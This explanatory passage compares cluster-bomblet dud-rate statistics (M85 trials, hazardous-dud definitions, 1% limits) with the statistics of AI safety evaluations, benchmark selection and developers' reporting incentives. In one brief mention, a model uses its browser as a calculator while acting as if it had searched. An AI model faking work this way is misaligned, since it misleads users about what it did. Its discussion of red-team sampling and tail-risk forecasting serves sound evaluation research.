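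Choosing questions cleverly may help more than Srivastava's proof suggests. The proof shows that an auditor who picks each question based on earlier answers gains little when the dangerous inputs are scattered at random. But real failures tend to follow a pattern. A fuze may fail on soft ground, for example, or a filter in a neglected language. A tester who guesses the pattern can choose questions that fit it, which may raise e from one in 10,000 to nearly one.

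Liu accepts that behavioural tests are useful for finding faults and for estimating risk within the range they cover. To certify a system for use, the auditor also needs a "bridge assumption", a reason to think that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. That reason could come from wider tests, limits on how the system is built, or trustworthy evidence about its internal workings.

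The same logic applies to a bomblet that an army has tested only on gravel, but physics gives engineers some idea of how it will perform on other ground. If they know that the fuze needs a sharp blow, they can predict more duds in mud before testing it there. Nobody has an equally dependable theory of which changes in a language model's situation will change its behaviour.

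## When do small samples and selected results make a system look better?

A small test makes the estimate of a failure rate uncertain, but does not by itself bias it toward making the system look more reliable. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time and many laboratories each test it 50 times. About 36% of them will see no failures, and 37% will see one, which gives the correct rate of 2%. The rest will see two or more and report at least 4%. The average of all the reports is still 2%.

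Noise from small samples makes a system look more reliable than it is when people read "no failures seen" as "no failures", or when someone publishes only the luckier results.

### What a clean test can support

If a system fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p, testers choose n so that a clean run would be unlikely at that rate, by convention no more than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives the zero-failure rule:

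n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate p of 1%, the formula gives n = 298.1, so testers need 299 tests without a failure. When p is small, n is close to 3/p. Twenty successful demonstrations in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

A large enough test can support a reliability claim even if it has a few failures. King and colleagues calculated the figures in the table for bomblets at 95% confidence, but the figures apply to any system.

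| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Tests needed if three fail | Most failures allowed in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 99 | 157 | 257 | 271 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 | 83 |
| Below 0.3% | 998 | 1,580 | 2,583 | 20 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 | 4 |
| Below 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 12,921 | 1 |

At a failure rate of exactly 1%, 10,000 bomblets would leave about 100 duds. To support a claim of less than 1%, a test of that size can leave no more than 83, which allows a margin for luck. The Norwegian trial left 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets, so it could not support that claim. The 0.92% result with the smaller firing charge could not support it either, because the searchers found 58 duds from 6,272 bomblets and the limit for that sample is about 49. But the trial did not prove that the rate was above 1%. If the rate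 were exactly 1%, a trial of 9,408 bomblets would leave at least 104 duds about one time in six.

The manufacturer's figure of 0.06% for armed duds is much harder to support. Supporting it would take a test of 4,992 bomblets with no armed duds, or 10,000 with at most one, and the Norwegians found nine armed duds.

A confidence level of 95% limits how often a bad product passes the test, but it does not mean that 95% of the products that pass are good. Suppose an army tests 299 bomblets of each of 100 types, where 90 types fail 1% of the time and the other 10 fail 0.01% of the time. On average, 4.5 of the bad types and 9.7 of the good ones will pass, so nearly a third of the types that pass are bad.

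Testers can also make a test easier to pass by deciding when to stop as they go. King and colleagues let a tester who sees a failure continue to the next, larger number of tests. A bomblet that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing at 299 tests. If the tester may go on to 473 after one failure, the chance of passing at either point is about 7.6%, and two more extensions raise it to about 11%. Fixing the number of tests in advance prevents this.

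The same statistics apply to safety tests in which a model receives harmful requests and a grader checks the answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses them to defend such tests against critics who consider them close to worthless. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other, and calculates how strongly a clean result (no harmful answers) favours the lower rate on 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. Even a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the higher rate is 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is hardly any evidence. Existing prompt sets can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but very little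 about rare ones.

### Tests that succeed or fail together

These calculations treat each test as independent, which is wrong if the tests come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together. Bomblets from the same shell form such a group, and the 9,408 in the Norwegian trial came from only 192 shells, with 49 in each.

Statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965:

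design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

If we assume that ρ is 0.05 for the bomblets, the design effect is 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4. The 9,408 bomblets then give about as much information as 2,800 independent ones, and the 95% interval for their failure rate widens from 0.9%–1.3% to about 0.8%–1.6%.

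Even strong clustering cannot explain the 10% failure rate in Lebanon. If the bomblets in each shell always either all worked or all failed, the trial would have only 192 independent observations, but the upper end of the interval would still be about 3.8%. The trial was large enough to detect a 10% failure rate if the bomblets had failed that often on the range.

Many AI test sets consist of a few templates filled in with different names, topics or numbers, and a model that handles one version will often handle the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the examples of reading tests with several questions about one passage and a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages. Kaur calculates that a set with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family provides only as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.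 At that rate, 520 prompts would count as about 153, too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, about 20 for each prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

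Clustering can also hide a failure. Suppose a model fails on every prompt built from 1% of all possible templates and never fails on the rest. A test with 500 prompts, each from a different template, would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, while one with 500 prompts from only ten templates would miss it about 90% of the time. For the same number of prompts, testers learn more by writing new templates than by adding variations to old ones.

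### Choosing the best of several results

Suppose a company tests five versions of a system 500 times each, and all five have a true failure rate of 2%. Each version should fail about ten times, but the counts will vary by chance, and the lowest will be 6.5 on average, a rate of 1.3%. If the company releases that version and accurately reports its test result, customers will still see a failure rate of 2%. With 20 versions, the lowest measured rate would be about 0.9% on average.

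Larger tests reduce this effect. If the company tested each of the five versions 5,000 times, the best score would be about 1.8%. Retesting the winner on new cases removes the bias, because its luck in the original test does not carry over.

The top score on a benchmark can partly reflect luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on 14 AI benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. From this they estimated that luck had raised the top score on the full benchmark by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

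On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the top two of 173 entries scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is small for systems that fail about a fifth of the tasks. It matters more for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that could not be ranked from their benchmark results.

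The correction was tested by choosing winners on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. It cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It assumes the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, so it corrects for luck but not for leaked questions or unrealistic tasks. Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent the winner's curse, because luck affects private tests too.

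A developer can create the same bias by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In its simulation, a developer whose models are worse on average overtakes a rival this way. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the developer has found a better model, but the part that came from luck disappears in use.

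Selecting favorable test results cannot alone explain why the M85 failed more often in Lebanon than in tests. The highest overall failure rate in the published tests is about three times the lowest, but it is still less than a quarter of the rate at the Lebanese sites.

### Rare failures in heavy use

When failures are rare, even an unbiased test usually underestimates the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on average once in 100,000 uses. A test of 3,000 cases will find no failures 97% of the time, giving an estimated rate of zero. Almost all the other tests will find one failure, giving a rate of about 0.03%, which is more than 30 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but a developer who runs the test once will probably see no failures. If customers then use the system a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

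*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model. A test of 3,000 cases with no failures only rules out failure rates above about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million uses, so a widely used model could pass it and still fail far more than ten times a day.

Testers must also recognise the failures they see. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 items sampled from real ChatGPT use for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the zero-failure rule, finding none would rule out rates above about 0.0004%. But the researchers assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out to 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high. They also note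 that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million.

Adding more prompts eventually becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 answers, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds that a model has the lower of the two rates. A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can help. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the higher harm rate is 0.1%, one failure of that attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

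Testing driverless cars raises the same problem of scale. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Automotive Fleet. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone could not establish how often such cars would kill or injure people.

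Proving a modest improvement takes even more driving. If driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths, testers must distinguish 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. The usual formula gives 1.645² × 0.872 / 0.218² ≈ 50 units of 100 million miles, or about 5 billion miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives 500 billion miles and 225 years, but the mileage is probably a misprint.

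Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes less driving. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system has a lower rate. These calculations assume that the risk per mile stays constant, even though developers keep changing the software and the roads they use it on. Companies have driven much further since 2016, but many of those miles were driven with passengers, so they are evidence from use rather than from tests before release.

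### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Researchers can learn more from a test by measuring how close a system came to failing. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Many requests therefore carried a small risk that a single answer did not reveal. The 74% is not a failure rate, because one harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count.

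In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used such small probabilities to forecast failures in larger numbers of requests. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability p that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour, then studied how the highest p grew as they added requests. In their model, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln(p) for the request with the highest p by the same factor.

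For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in requests gives a p of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 2% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

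This method assumes that the tail (the rare and most dangerous requests) follows a Gumbel distribution. Statistical theory gives reasons to expect this, but a small test may not include requests extreme enough to show it. The method also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, so it does not cover users who adapt their requests to the model.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the worst request, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. They checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A service with billions of requests would need a longer extrapolation,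 which nobody could fully check in advance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the forecasts more accurate by giving the model extra training that makes its tail easier to predict.

Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single request without assuming a shape for the tail. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. Their estimates largely matched those from ordinary sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many answers.

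The method works well only if the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the copy rarely does, the estimate will probably be too low. Testers also need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. An accurate estimate for one request may not apply to a similar one, because harmless-looking rewording sometimes changed the risk by several powers of ten.

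Other methods look for the inputs that cause most of the failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on arithmetic problems whose names and numbers could be changed. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Testing such values more often, then correcting for the extra tests, cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The factor was usually below 20, and the number of runs barely fell where failures were spread widely, so the method depends on failures being concentrated in inputs that the search can find. For some problems the researchers saw no failures in a million runs, but at 99% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 0.00053%, or about five per million.

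If failures come in degrees, testers can estimate how often the worst ones occur by working up from milder ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce answers longer than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 4,000. Testers can multiply these three probabilities to find that 0.1% of prompts produce the longest answers, without having to measure such a small probability directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The approach assumes that milder failures lead towards severe ones, so it would be little help with a failure that has no milder form. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often such answers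 occur in real use.

Even a large sample cannot correct for a test that differs from real use. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They replayed real conversations using the new model and predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live product.

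## Who gains from a low failure figure, and how does that shape what is counted?

Makers and owners usually test their own products, and they gain from a low failure rate. An arms company can sell its bomblet, an army can keep its shells, and an AI company can release its model sooner. These interests can affect the published figure even if everyone is honest, because one set of tests can produce several correct figures and someone has to choose among them.

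### Counting only the armed duds

King and colleagues illustrate the hazardous dud rate with an imaginary test of 5,000 bomblets that leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the hazardous dud rate, which counts only armed duds, is 0.7%. At arms talks in Geneva in May 2007, Germany proposed a rule that would have stopped the use of submunitions only if their hazardous dud rate was 1% or more. If the same share of duds were armed as in the Norwegian trial (nine of 104), a bomblet could fail about 11% of the time and still be allowed.

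The distinction has some basis in how the fuze works. An armed dud may need only a knock to explode, while an unarmed one has to arm first. The M85's manufacturer said a safety mechanism kept people from arming a dud by hand. The Norwegian army and its scientists also believed unarmed M85 duds were safe and, according to Norwegian People's Aid, designed handling tests to prove it.

The scientists put 93 unarmed M85 duds from the 2006 trial into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded (19.4%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%). When they dropped duds 12 metres onto a steel floor, 2.4% exploded. Tests with inert bomblets showed that one light hammer blow could arm the fuze.

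The result means unarmed duds can't be treated as harmless. But half an hour in a cement mixer is much harsher than being picked up, so 19.4% is not the risk to a child who finds one. The table shows how much the definition matters for the Norwegian trial.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Bomblets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dud, larger firing charge only | 46 | 3,136 | 1.47% |
| Any dud | 104 | 9,408 | 1.11% |
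| Any dud, smaller firing charge only | 58 | 6,272 | 0.92% |
| Armed duds, plus unarmed ones that exploded in the mixer | 27 | 9,408 | 0.29% |
| Armed duds only | 9 | 9,408 | 0.10% |

A government with a 1% limit to meet could truthfully quote any of the last three rows.

In February 2007, Israel Military Industries, the manufacturer of the M85 bomblet, wrote to an Australian Senate committee that was considering a ban on cluster munitions. It compared the M85's hazardous dud rate of 0.06%, which counted only armed duds, with rates of 20% to 40% that the UN had reported for American bomblets. The American figures counted every dud, armed or not, so most of the M85's apparent advantage came from the difference in definition.

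### Averaging a bad result with a good one

The UK Ministry of Defence got its 1.9% failure rate for the M85 by combining 0.74% from acceptance tests of new shells with 2.3% from 2005 firings of shells already in service. It gave the combined figure in a 2006 letter to the campaign group Landmine Action.

The calculation looks sound. A simple average would have been 1.5%, and the ministry would get 1.9% if about three-quarters of the bomblets came from the 2005 firings. But acceptance tests show whether a factory has delivered good ammunition, while in-service tests show how the ammunition performs after some years in storage. A commander about to fire stored shells needs the in-service failure rate, and averaging it with the acceptance result makes it look lower.

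The 1.9% average was also below the "proven maximum" of 2% that Ingram had given Parliament, as Hansard records, while the 2.3% result contradicted that claim. There is no evidence that the ministry combined the results to get below 2%, and it did disclose the 2.3% figure, though only after a Freedom of Information Act request.

American officials had a wider range of results to choose from. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) compares a 2004 Pentagon report to Congress with earlier military studies of the same weapons. The Pentagon report gave a failure rate of 3% for the bomblets in the main artillery shells, but an army study in 2000 had given 14%. For the bomblets in MLRS rockets, the report gave 5%, but an earlier study had given 16% to 23%. The United States owned about 402 million of the artillery bomblets and 282 million of the rocket bomblets. Firing them all would have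 left about 26 million duds at the newer rates and at least 101 million at the older ones.

Human Rights Watch could not determine why the artillery figure had fallen. The Pentagon report relied on acceptance tests and routine tests of stored ammunition, so the choice of tests may explain much of the difference.

### What depended on 1%

A low failure rate became more valuable once governments started setting a 1% limit in their rules. In January 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 must fail less than 1% of the time unless granted a waiver. The order did not apply to the roughly 728 million submunitions the United States already owned.

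A stricter policy in 2008 barred US forces from using cluster munitions after 2018 if they left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Only one American weapon met that standard, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020), so the military would have had to give up more than 99.9% of its stock. In November 2017, a year before the deadline, the Pentagon dropped the requirement and let senior commanders approve the older weapons. New purchases could now qualify by meeting the 1% limit, by having certain safety features, or by falling outside the ban in the 2008 Convention.

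The Pentagon therefore changed the rule rather than the figures. Its 2004 report had given failure rates of 2% to 6% for most of the stock, well below other estimates but still above the limit. Officials stood to lose nearly all their cluster munitions under the rule, so they would have had a strong reason to invent results if they had been willing to.

Whether a bomblet meets the American export rule can depend on a few words. The rule allows a sale only if the submunitions, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". "After arming" seems to exclude bomblets that never arm, as the hazardous dud rate does. The M85 would have passed easily on the Norwegian range, where only nine of the 9,313 that armed failed to explode. The requirement to cover operational environments is much more demanding, because about 5% of the M85s at the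 Lebanese sites were armed duds.

Norwegian People's Aid recalls that in the negotiations for the 2008 treaty, many states argued for exempting submunitions with self-destruct devices, and some wanted a maximum failure rate of 1%. The owners of such weapons had a lot to lose. Norway's 53,000 cluster shells, for example, made up 40% of its artillery ammunition. In separate talks that continued until 2011, the United States supported exempting cluster munitions if the manufacturer stated a 1% failure rate, so the company selling the weapon would also have supplied the evidence that it was legal.

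### Why 1% and not 2%?

Moyes, who edited the study by King and colleagues, put this question to Norwegian officials before their 2006 trial. He also asked what analysis had shown 1% to be an effective limit. He believed producers and users had chosen 1% because it was the lowest failure rate they could reasonably achieve in tests, without considering how many duds civilians could tolerate.

Moyes called this the most probable explanation but had no document to prove it. American experience partly supports him. Almost no existing weapons met the limit, but it was about what the best new designs could achieve on a test range. That makes it a reasonable target for engineers but a poor measure of danger, because the number of duds also depends on how many bomblets an army fires. If all the bomblets that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006 had met the limit, they would still have left about 40,000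 duds.

A low official figure can also change how soldiers use a weapon. Human Rights Watch reported after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the M85's promised reliability had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with it.

### What AI developers choose to report

AI developers have even more results to choose from, because they can run many benchmarks on several versions of a model, with different instructions and settings. Outsiders seldom have a second result to compare with the published one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined public results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score.

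Benchmark results often came from someone other than the developer, particularly for safety benchmarks, where the developer was the only source for 0.8% of results. For benchmarks that test AI agents, the share was 15.1%. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published a score, the outsiders supplied on average 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

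Some developers have chosen the most favourable version of a model for each test. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could have been accurate for the version tested, but users would have had no single model that matched all of them.

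Chatbot Arena similarly let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries and counts 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4. In its simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their match-ups.

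The researchers also submitted several private versions to the real website and found that this could give an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. The website's policy allowed the companies to choose among their versions.

Outsiders have sometimes measured lower scores than developers published. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the example of a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on a test of general knowledge in Google's own paper but 65.22% when other researchers ran the test. Both runs used the same number of worked examples in the prompt. The difference may still have an innocent cause, such as differently worded instructions.

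A broader comparison, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found no statistically significant evidence that leading developers' models look more capable on benchmarks the developers report than on those they don't. Such a gap would be expected if developers were tuning their models to the published benchmarks or publishing only flattering results. The study compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones. It could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had only these 19 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published even one score on it.

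Missing scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the best models now score so highly on these tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Developers may also drop a benchmark to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison, and an outsider can't tell from the missing score which reason applies.

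### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Some AI companies' safety policies have thresholds that work much like the 1% limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold for models that greatly accelerate AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to other causes such as more computing power.

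Anthropic therefore has to decide how to measure capability, which past period to compare against, and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it also wrote a private version that was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two "plausible".

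For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of the report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

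METR's own measurements show how easily an honest estimate could fall on either side of two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and counting only that part would lower the main estimate to about 1.7.

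Anthropic did not clearly gain by reporting a low figure. Crossing one of its own thresholds invites scrutiny, but the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may welcome faster progress. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. In early November, the company warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

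### Organisations that publish bad results

Norway published the result of a trial of its cluster munition shells even though the failure rate, 1.11%, exceeded its own limit. *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), John Borrie's history of the cluster munitions treaty for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how officials let critics question the trial plans beforehand. Moyes feared that officials might rig the trial or manipulate the results. King, who also attended, recalled that they could easily have kept him out and were "unbelievably fair-minded". In November 2006, after the trial, the government extended its moratorium on using the shells until there was an international ban.

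By then, Norway's politicians no longer needed a low figure. The governing coalition had promised in 2005 to work for a ban on cluster bombs, and in October 2006, before the trial result was public, the foreign minister told parliament that Norway would lead the effort. The army still stood to lose its shells, and its scientists trusted them. The trial may have been more trustworthy because people with opposite interests were watching it.

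AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had volunteered much new information in its August report, including some alarming findings, but he was presuming that it had not silently left out the worst. Voluntary disclosures show that a company will publish some bad news, but they don't show how much it has withheld.

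### What critics gain

Campaigners have as much at stake in the failure figure as manufacturers do, because a high one helps their case. Before the Norwegian trial, Østern wrote to fellow campaigners that the shells would be a problem even if fewer than 1% of the bomblets failed, and that she did not expect the rate to be that low. She later co-wrote the M85 study. Her prediction was right, but a researcher who wants a particular conclusion may examine a disappointing result more closely than a welcome one.

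High figures also spread before anyone had checked them. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a campaigner told Canadian parliamentarians that the UN was talking about a 40% failure rate in Lebanon, but said he found this hard to believe. The coordination centre there later settled on 25% for all types of bomblet. The M85's manufacturer also had an interest in high failure rates for American bomblets, because they made its own product look better.

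Organisations that evaluate AI have mixed incentives. An alarming result brings attention and perhaps funding, but after a harsh one they could lose access to the next model. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. For an earlier review of a different part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

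### How to tell an incentive from an honest mistake

A published failure rate may be too low because the product's owner benefits from a low figure, but tests on hard, flat ground would give a low figure even if nobody cared about the result. To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers need to compare measurements of the same product, under the same conditions, by people with different interests.

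The M85 manufacturer's figure of 0.06% for armed duds lies within the 95% interval of the Norwegian result (about 0.05% to 0.18%), so the comparison gives no evidence that the manufacturer understated that rate. If commercial interest influenced the manufacturer, it influenced the choice to publish the rate of armed duds instead of the failure rate, which was more than ten times as high in the Norwegian trial.

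The 180 AI results that both a developer and an outsider have reported would allow a similar check. If the two sets of results differed only by chance, the differences should favour the developer about half the time. Five out of five would favour the developer only about 3% of the time, and a large majority out of 180 would be very hard to explain as luck. Even then, researchers would have to rule out harmless causes, such as developers knowing better how to run their own models.

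Another approach is to check whether people report a number more often when it is flattering. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 cases in which scientists had used AI in place of an older method, and found no evidence that they reported the computing cost more often when the AI method had performed better (p = 0.814, so chance alone would usually produce a difference at least that large). This check works only if the outcome is known even where the cost is missing. Outsiders don't know the results of unpublished safety tests, so they would need a list of planned tests, written before anyone ran them.

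If developers adjust their analysis until they pass, their results should bunch just below the limit, with few just above it. The British average of 1.9% against a stated maximum of 2% fits that pattern, as does Anthropic's "not yet" at an estimated 1.97. But two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence, and some results will fall close to a limit even when the analysis is honest.

Testimony about motives is seldom conclusive. Until 2006, Norway's military called its shells "cargo ammunition" and denied that they were cluster munitions. The journalist who exposed this considered it deliberate disinformation, but defence officials insisted to Borrie that they had sincerely thought the shells were a different and far more reliable weapon. Dullum's behaviour supports the officials to some extent. When he arrived in Lebanon in October 2006, he argued with the head of the UN's clearance programme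 that only 1% of M85s failed, and he changed his mind after seeing the duds.

Private documents are better evidence because they show what an organisation believed when it published a figure. METR could compare two versions of Anthropic's August report, and the public one expressed less doubt. The company's best guess was still below two, so the public statement was not false, and someone may have cut the doubt only to shorten the text. METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low (METR (2026)). Two reports that were more reassuring than their evidence justified are a reason for suspicion, but reviewers look hardest for that kind of error. A fairer test would be to check whether Anthropic also leaves out its doubts when they would make a model look safer.

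## Who can check the figure once a system is in use?

Comparing a published failure rate with real use requires failures that can be found, a count of all uses, access to the evidence, and freedom to publish the result. If some failures can't be found, the measured rate will be too low. The rate can't be calculated without the number of uses, since 100 failures are 1% of 10,000 uses but 0.001% of 10 million. Both counts must also cover the same product, place and period.

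The survey of M85 sites in Lebanon came close to meeting all four conditions. The duds stayed on the ground, the teams could tell from debris how many shells had opened, they could enter the sites, and a charity was free to publish what they found. Outsiders seldom have such good conditions for checking other weapons, and the conditions are worse for most AI systems.

### Armies keep the count of what they fire

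Clearance teams can often count duds, but the army that fired the shells has the best record of how many it fired. In 2005, Kenneth Israel's task force recommended a database of munitions and strike locations that all branches of the US armed forces could use during combat and immediately afterwards. It would have let commanders steer troops away from likely duds and shown clearance teams where to look.

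Such a database would record how many munitions were used but not how many failed. The task force found that US forces did not normally document the number or location of duds. It suggested fitting new munitions with radio tags so that searchers could find the ones that failed. For old stock, it thought it might make sense to tag only the containers, because installing a tag in every stored munition would cost far more than the tag itself.

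The military's suppliers knew little about failures in combat either. Fuze manufacturers had no direct contact with commanders in the field and no central record of how their products had performed there. So a company could keep improving a fuze based on test results while its customers saw quite different failures.

The proposal was meant to help the military, and an outside researcher would still have needed permission to see the records. An army has a reason to refuse during a war, since a list of strikes could show an enemy how the army fights and how much ammunition it has left. That reason weakens after the war, when the same list could save the lives of people clearing the land.

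The 2008 treaty could make some of these records available. Under the text adopted by the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), a state that used cluster munitions before joining is "strongly encouraged" to help the affected country, including by providing, where available, the types and quantities used and the precise locations of the strikes. But the provision applies only when both countries have joined. Lebanon has joined and Israel has not, so it does not cover the M85 sites.

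### The 2.35% claim for shells sent to Ukraine

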